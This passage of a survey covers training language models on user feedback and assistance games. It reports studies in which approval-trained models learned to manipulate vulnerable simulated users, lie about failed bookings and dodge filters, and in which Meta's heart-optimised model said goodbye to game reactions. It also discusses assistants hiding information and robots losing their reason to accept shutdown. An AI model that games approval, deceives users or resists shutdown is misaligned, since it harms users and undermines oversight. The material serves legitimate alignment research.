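To measure what users contributed, the researchers also trained models in the same way but without the feedback or the profile. The table gives win rates on two tests. In AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to standard instructions with those of a reference model. These win rates are corrected for length. In the other test, OpenAI's o3 compares the model's answers in held-out WildChat conversations with ChatGPT's original ones.

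| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | WildChat conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9% | 32.5% |
| Rewrites without feedback | 34.7% | 46.3% |
| Rewrites guided by feedback | 35.2% | 52.0% |
| Rewards without a profile | 77.0% | 47.9% |
| Rewards with a profile | 77.9% | 51.3% |

The profile accounts for only 0.9 points of the 77.9% on AlpacaEval, as expected for a benchmark with no individual users to adapt to. On WildChat, feedback added 5.7 points and the profile 3.4. The WildChat judge also read a profile of the user, so the test partly measures how well answers fit a profile, which is what training aimed for. In a study with ten human judges, both methods beat the untrained model more than 70% of the time, but the judges did not compare them with the versions trained without feedback or profiles.

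Filtering mattered more than either. Without it, training on guided rewrites improved results by only about three points on each kind of test. Because the reward model does the filtering, it strongly influences which user corrections the model learns from.

Feedback-guided rewrites also raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%, but the feedback came from simulated users. The researchers took 10,000 incorrect math solutions from a dataset in which people had marked each step as right or wrong. A simulated user then commented on each one, with remarks such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". These users never supplied the right answer, but they always identified the first wrong step, which many real users could not do. The only baseline was the untrained model, so the result doesn't show whether the comments helped more than asking the model to try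 again.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) had GPT-4o-mini replace answers that real users had criticised, either with or without seeing the criticism, and trained smaller models on the new answers. Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 6.86 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, when GPT-4o-mini had seen the criticism in WildChat, and 6.38 when it had not. But on the longer and harder requests in WildBench, Vicuna scored 23.4 with the criticism and 28.0 without it, compared with 26.0 before this training. One possible reason is that learning to infer unstated wishes makes a model follow clear instructions less closely.

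Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the way researchers evaluate such rewrites. They planted errors in 2,000 answers. An example of this kind of error is a database command that would delete every account instead of only the inactive ones. Gemini 3 Flash repaired 95.6% of the errors when simulated feedback explained the fix, and 86.3% without feedback. For 1,000 real complaints, the figures were 89% with feedback and 70% without.

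When only the rewrite with feedback had fixed the problem, a stronger AI judge preferred that rewrite in just 55% of the cases with planted errors and 34% of those with real complaints. Comparisons by AI judges may therefore understate the value of feedback, because a judge that doesn't detect a problem can't credit a rewrite for fixing it.

The evidence from planted errors is stronger than the evidence from real complaints, where the automatic check of whether a rewrite had fixed the problem agreed poorly with human annotation. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.24 for real complaints and 0.81 for planted errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also did not train a model on the revised answers.

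Accurate feedback from one user can be wrong for others. An AI filter judged that only 47.9% of the real complaints should apply to everyone who asks the same question. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, that correction is useful for the user's profile, but using it in general training would push the model towards giving everyone vegan recipes.

### Learning from the next message directly

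Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without rewrites, preference pairs and reward models. They show the model the user's next message and measure how this changes the probability of each token in its previous answer:

advantage of a token = log(probability given the next message / probability without it)

In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that the answer should have been one word. Suppose the complaint lowers the probability of the comma after "YES" from 0.6 to 0.06. The comma's advantage is then log(0.06/0.6), or about −2.3, so training makes the comma less likely. If the user had changed the subject instead, the probabilities would have stayed nearly the same and the model would have learned almost nothing.

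Training on 14,000 WildChat conversations selected for feedback raised Qwen3 8B's score on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 49.3% to 51.9%. Training on randomly chosen conversations raised it to 50.7% but slightly lowered the model's score on hard math and coding prompts, from 14.0% to 13.4%.

The method depends on the model responding sensibly to objections. If a user insists that muscle turns into fat and the model tends to give in, the user's message will make the model more likely to agree, and training will carry that agreement over to later conversations. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't by itself distinguish benign signals from adversarial ones.

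### Rewarding the whole conversation

A model can also avoid complaints by asking what the user wants before it answers. CollabLLM, the method mentioned earlier that simulates the next few turns of a conversation, rewards a reply by the average of this quantity over the simulated continuations:

task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

Task success might be the share of tests that a program passes. The second term is a penalty of λ for each token the user has to read or write, with the total capped at 1. An AI judge scores interactivity from 0 to 1.

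In one case, a simulated user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model's program also removed punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't requested, and it was still wrong after the user objected. CollabLLM's first reply was a question about the details, and the program it then wrote passed every test. That question earns a high reward only if the simulated conversation runs long enough to include the program.

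Asking questions has a cost when the request is already clear. Wu and colleagues tested CollabLLM on questions that a dataset labels as ambiguous or clear:

| Model | Asked for clarification when the question was ambiguous | Answered directly when it was clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 95.6% |
| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 72.3% |

By these figures, CollabLLM would choose the right action more often than GPT-4o only if more than about 38% of questions were ambiguous. It had trained on coding conversations, not this dataset, so more training might improve the balance.

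The human study is important because CollabLLM had trained only with simulated users. Each of the 201 participants wrote a blog post, story or personal statement over at least eight turns with one of three assistants. The gains in satisfaction and time reported earlier were relative to an ordinary Llama model. Users also spent 15.6% less time with CollabLLM than with a Llama model prompted to ask questions. One participant said the prompted model "asked me the same questions over and over", but a participant using CollabLLM also had to repeat information.

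### Whether users got what they came for

In the CollabLLM study, participants rated their documents and the interaction. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) also asked people what they had been trying to do and how it had gone. Over two weeks, 25 college students used a browser extension to submit 194 ChatGPT conversations with these comments. The researchers counted a conversation as a failure only if the student's comments or rating indicated that the goal had not been met.

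The average satisfaction rating was 4.19 out of 5, but 23% of the conversations failed. One student sent 16 follow-up messages, rated the conversation 4 and called it helpful, but added that about 10% of it was inaccurate. A company that trained on the rating alone would have treated this conversation as a success.

Conversations with follow-up messages failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for those without. People often continue because the first answer was bad, so continuing didn't necessarily cause the failures. Even so, the difference is a reason not to reward a model for longer conversations. The figures also imply that about nine of the 45 failures came in conversations with no follow-up message, so methods that learn from complaints would have missed them.

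The students chose which conversations to submit, so the failure rate is not an estimate for ChatGPT users in general.

### Training on approval can teach manipulation

Thumbs-up ratings are easier to collect than accounts of what happened, and OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o after adding them to its training. The most serious objection to learning from users is that a model could learn to manipulate the people whose approval it needs. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with simulated users in four settings:

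| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful desire, such as using drugs | To encourage the behaviour |
| Booking | No mention that the booking had failed | To claim success or discourage the trip |
| Advice | A harmful choice that the user then enjoyed | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

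The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, which had already been through safety training. In each round, a language model simulating the users rated the conversations. The researchers labelled the top sixteenth as good and the bottom sixteenth as bad, then trained the model on both groups. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

At first, every simulated user rewarded such behaviour. The researchers then made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Background notes described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving the others appropriate advice. The effect did not depend on notes that called users gullible.

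Being rare doesn't protect a group of users if the model can recognise them. Suppose 2% of users are gameable, and encouragement gets a reward of 1 from them and −1 from anyone else, while sound advice gets 0. The average reward is −0.96 if the model encourages everyone, 0 if it gives everyone sound advice, and 0.02 if it encourages only the gameable users. The formula for the optimal policy applies to each prompt separately, and the prompt includes the background notes, so the policy can treat the two groups differently.

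### Safeguards that failed

Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety data into the training. In the therapy setting, this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. But it improved the model's scores on tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. When only 2% of users were gameable, the model scored no differently from the original on those tests, even without the safety data.

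They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. They tried four versions of this filter: a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point harm scale, and one that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every case. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead, which the filter was less likely to catch.

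All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the set-up were unrealistic. For example, the booking tool always failed, and in the advice setting harmful choices led to good experiences. The experiment shows that a model can learn through ordinary training to find and exploit a vulnerable minority, but not how many real users would reward manipulation or how clearly a model could identify them.

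The closest evidence from real users comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models partly to earn heart reactions in the company's chatbot. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline, or about 128 per 100,000 responses instead of 100. Its offline score for helpfulness fell by 16%. Because users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, the model began to say goodbye when users weren't leaving, and the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions, whereas CollabLLM learned to ask more.

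This is much milder than the simulated manipulation. But the main result is an average over all users, which can hide harm to a few. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where some users may be especially dependent on the chatbot.

### Independent raters and later outcomes

Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the annotators who will judge it, so it can't target their individual weaknesses. It can still exploit mistakes that most annotators make. Independent raters would probably reject a reply that encouraged someone to use drugs, whatever the user thought of it. They would be less help with the booking if they couldn't see the error message either, and they may not know what the user wanted.

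Developers could therefore learn what people want from users and let independent raters decide which replies are acceptable. If they combine the two in a weighted sum, enough user approval can outweigh a poor helpfulness score. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, though they did not test this. The failed filters show that how well such a rule works depends on the judge that applies it.

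Measuring outcomes would help with some of the remaining cases. Checking for a valid ticket would expose a false claim that the booking had succeeded, but not a model that talked the user out of travelling, because that user would never expect a ticket. To catch that, developers would need to ask what the user had originally wanted, as the student study did, and a persuaded user might still report being satisfied.

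### Consent and privacy

WildChat offered people free access to GPT models in exchange for their conversations. The exchange was fairly clear to users, but they may also have written about friends, patients or colleagues who never agreed to it. Liu and colleagues warn that training on people's conversations could leak private information.

A profile that summarises many conversations can reveal more about a user than any one of them. The details that help a model suit a user could also help it identify someone who is easy to manipulate. Agreeing to share one conversation is therefore different from agreeing to let a company build a profile and train on it.

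Kleine Buening and colleagues call for transparency, consent and governance without specifying the rules. The student study offers one practical design, in which participants chose each conversation they submitted, did not need an account, and could review or delete their submissions at any time. This design is easier to apply to evaluation than to training, because deleting a conversation from a dataset doesn't remove its influence from a model already trained on it. Some people also won't share sensitive conversations, so developers who respect that choice will learn less about how their models handle such conversations.

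## Assistants that treat the user's goal as unknown

A model trained on users' approval can learn to manipulate them. In an assistance game, the assistant instead treats what a person says and does as evidence about a goal that only the person knows. Its reward depends on whether the person reaches that goal, regardless of what they think of the assistant.

### Two players and one hidden goal

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes an assistant that sees what a person does but not what they are trying to achieve. In one test, the assistant guessed which folder a computer user was looking for and offered shortcuts. The paper treats the person as part of the environment, with habits that need not be optimal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead treats the person as a second player,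 who can also act to inform the assistant.

Each game begins with a goal, written θ, drawn at random from a known distribution. Only the person sees it. At each step t, both players see the situation s and choose actions, a_H for the human and a_R for the assistant (or robot). The human's policy, π_H, chooses an action based on the situation and θ. The assistant's policy, π_R, has only the history of situations and actions to go on. Both players receive the same reward, so they share one joint return:

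J(π_H, π_R) = E[Σ γ^(t−1) · R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)]

Here E averages over possible goals and chance events, and γ gives later rewards less weight. In an assistance game, the person acts in the environment alongside the assistant, whereas in RLHF the person only judges outputs from outside it. The assistant assigns probabilities to several possible goals and revises those probabilities as it goes.

Because the person and the robot share the same reward, the person has a reason to teach the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person makes two items, each a staple or a paperclip, while a robot watches. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. If they ignored the robot, they would make two staples, worth 1.02. This would show the robot only that they prefer staples, and since most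 people who prefer staples do so more strongly, it would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead made one of each, they would lose 0.02, but the robot would make 50 of each, worth 50.

### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a table at Luigi's, in a city with two restaurants of that name. The assistant assigns a 60% probability to the user meaning the first and 40% to the second. Booking the right one is worth 1, booking the wrong one is worth −1, and asking a question is worth −0.2 because it takes the user time and effort.

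| Choice | Average value |
|---|---|
| Book the first restaurant now | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2 |
| Ask, then book the right one | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |

In general, the assistant should ask if

average value of the best action after the answer − cost of asking > value of the best action now

The value of information is the improvement an answer brings, before subtracting the penalty for asking. If p is the probability that the user wants the likelier restaurant, this value is 1 − (2p − 1), or 2(1 − p). With a penalty of 0.2, the assistant should ask unless it is more than 90% sure. If a wrong booking were worth −10 instead of −1, it should ask unless it is more than 98% sure.

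In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) apply this rule to language models and add that users can often correct a mistake afterwards. If a wrong booking can be fixed with a total loss of only 0.3, booking at once is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88, which is more than asking is worth. They also criticise methods that choose whichever question reduces uncertainty the most. Learning that the dinner is for a birthday tells the assistant something about the user, but it doesn't help if it doesn't affect which restaurant to book.

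Rating single replies can discourage an assistant from asking useful questions. A rater who sees only the assistant's first reply might give a question −0.2, because it takes the user some effort to answer and hasn't produced a booking. Guessing and booking immediately averages 0.2, so the reward model learns to score guessing higher than asking.

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that this is why language models often answer ambiguous requests without asking for clarification. They used simulated users to answer each clarifying question, then labelled the question by how many of those users got the answer they expected. If a question and a direct answer tied, they preferred the direct answer, to avoid needless questions. Training on these labels instead of standard ones improved the match between three small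 models' answers and the expected answers by 4 to 5%. CollabLLM's training, described earlier, also takes several future turns into account for the same reason.

### The argument against deception

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, say that assistance games remove the incentives for deception found in RLHF. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. The assistant earns reward when the person reaches their goal, whether or not they approve of the assistant.
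2. Giving someone a false belief does not change what has already happened.
3. So misleading the person can increase the reward only by changing what the person does next.
4. The person has the same goal and uses information well, so accurate information leads to better actions.
5. So the assistant gains nothing by misleading the person.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that supports this. An assistant installs CUDA on a machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so the person does nothing and both the person and the assistant get 0. If the assistant turns logging on, the person runs the experiment only when the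 installation has worked, which is worth 0.5 on average. The assistant's best policy is therefore to reveal errors, whereas RLHF taught the agent in the earlier CUDA example to hide them.

But the fourth premise can fail, and Emmons and colleagues identify three situations in which even an assistant that fully shares the person's goal may do best by giving them less information:

- **The assistant knows something it cannot say.** It can see which versions of CUDA will work on the machine, but its only way to tell the person is to remove the others from the list.
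- **The person makes mistakes.** One of two commands is better, by either 1 or 7 points. A full manual gives the exact difference, while a summary says only which command is better, so the expected difference is 4. If the person chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, the summary leads to an average of 3.93 points and the manual to 3.86, because the person often chooses wrongly when the difference is only 1.
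- **The assistant wants to learn a preference.** A user has to choose between two similar computers. The assistant makes one look like a different type to find out which type the user prefers, so that it can choose better for them later.

Emmons and colleagues call this interference, not deception, because a person who knew the assistant's policy could still form well-calibrated beliefs. Real users don't know the policy, and most would probably consider the disguised computer a lie. The researchers prove that if the assistant and user can exchange messages freely and understand each other, the assistant never needs to shorten the list or disguise a computer. In practice, reading messages takes time and people misunderstand them. Someone who makes mistakes may also choose better with less information, even when neither the user nor the assistant has private information. In a simulated choice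 among five products, an assistant whose user chose almost at random did best by hiding four of them, effectively making the choice itself.

The first premise is also hard to satisfy outside a game, because training requires calculating the true reward. A simulation can do this because the goal is part of its code. For real users, developers would need a judge who knows what each user wanted and whether they got it. The assistant can learn to exploit any mistake the judge makes consistently.

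### When the assistant misreads people

To infer a goal from behaviour, the assistant needs a model of how people with each goal would act. It multiplies the prior probability of each goal by the chance that someone with that goal would take the observed action, then rescales the results so they add up to one.

Suppose the user who wants a table at Luigi's opens the first restaurant's menu. The assistant assumes that only 1% of people open the wrong restaurant's menu, so it becomes 99% sure that the user means the first restaurant and books it. If 30% of people actually open the wrong menu, the correct probability is only 78%. Booking is then worth 0.56 on average, while asking would still be worth 0.8. Because the assistant underestimates how often people open the wrong menu, it skips a question that would have settled which restaurant the user meant.

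Expecting people to make too many mistakes also causes problems, because the assistant then learns little from what they do. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot did best when it expected the person to be fairly competent but not perfect.

Wrong models also affect safety. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) shows that a robot that is unsure of its goal has a reason to leave its off switch working, since a person pressing it is evidence that the robot's plan is bad. This holds only if the person is rational enough. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person's rationality is limited, the robot will leave the switch working only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that a robot with a wrong model of the reward can lose its reason to obey shutdown commands.

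This approach assumes that the user has a fixed goal. Someone asking whether to change careers may still be working out what they want, so an assistant that treats each message as evidence of a fixed goal could settle on one too early.

### Building houses in Minecraft

Assistance games are very hard to solve. Fern and colleagues proved that finding the assistant's best policy is intractable in the worst case, even if the environment is deterministic. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation exponentially by using the fact that the human has full information. But according to Laidlaw and colleagues, studies before theirs still used fewer than 20 possible goals.

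Laidlaw and colleagues' game has more than 10^400 possible goals. It takes place in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. Only the human sees the plan of the house they are building. Both the human and the assistant can move, place blocks and break them in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. A correct change earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1.

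The researchers first trained an assistant with PPO, using a simulated human that imitated recorded players. The assistant had to learn to predict the house and act on its predictions at the same time, from a reward that also depended on the human's actions. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing.

AssistanceZero separates the two tasks. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by searching through possible moves. AlphaZero's search relies on knowing the rules and what counts as winning, but the assistant knows neither the house nor what the human will do next. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to make four kinds of output:

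1. The probability of each block type at each position in the finished house.
2. The probability of each action the human might take next.
3. Promising actions for the assistant.
4. An estimate of the total reward still to come.

The first two let the program simulate what would happen after each possible action and estimate the reward. The last two guide the search towards promising actions. After each batch of play, the program trains the network on the actual houses, the human's actions, the rewards and the choices that the search favoured.

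The researchers tested the assistants on houses that were not in the training data:

| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Plain PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best adjusted PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did just as well without search during testing, so its advantage came from what the network had learned in training. The best PPO version was rewarded only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the human from building.

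They also compared eight models of human players. A model trained to maximise reward finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. A model that only imitated people finished 9%, because its small errors accumulated. The most realistic models combined imitation with planning, and one finished 26%. Assistants trained with the reward-maximising models generally helped the other simulated humans least.

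In the final test, 16 people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper, in varying order. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness 3.1, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. Participants were impressed that AssistanceZero often removed the remaining wrong blocks after they had broken one or two.

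This shows that the method can infer a complex goal from a real person's actions. But the comparison didn't include an RLHF-trained assistant, because Laidlaw and colleagues thought single moves in the game would be hard to judge. The study also didn't test the argument about deception, since the players could see each other's actions and the assistant couldn't send messages.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, gives efficient algorithms for two players who have to learn to cooperate over many rounds. The algorithms approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward of the best pair of policies. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a standard assumption about hard computing problems is false.

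### Language models

Laidlaw and colleagues also sketch how to train a chatbot this way. The actions are messages, and the hidden goal is a written description of a task. One language model plays the user, and another, given the description, judges at the end whether the task is complete.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have built a language-model assistant that plays an assistance game without extra training. Before each reply, the model lists possible intentions behind the request and estimates how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to several possible questions and asks one only if the expected improvement is large enough to justify asking.

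In simulated cooking tasks, users had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. The assistant satisfied 56 to 59% of them, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It had been shown examples of other users' preferences, and without them it satisfied about 50%. On ambiguous factual questions, when users could correct a wrong answer, a small version of the assistant asked fewer questions and relied on corrections, as it should under the theory. Ordinary reasoning models did not behave this way, and asked very few questions when given more time to think. All the users were simulated, and the method looks only one question ahead.

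*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the full training recipe, though it doesn't describe its set-up as an assistance game. The researchers gave the user's goal to the simulated user and the AI judges, but gave the assistant only the conversation. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter model with different simulated users, then had 283 people compare the results.

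People preferred the trained assistant to the original only 51% of the time, no better than chance, when the simulated user in training was a language model told to play the part. They preferred the trained assistant 58% of the time when the simulated user was a model fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat. Role-playing models tend to be too cooperative and to write unusually clear messages, so training with them includes few of the confusing messages that real users write. Using a larger role-playing model did not help.

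Other work keeps the simulated user but does not base the reward on the user's hidden goal. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains the assistant to maximise its average rating over a conversation, with ratings from either the simulated user or a separate judge. When the simulated user gives the ratings, the assistant again earns reward for approval, so the first premise of the argument against deception no longer holds.
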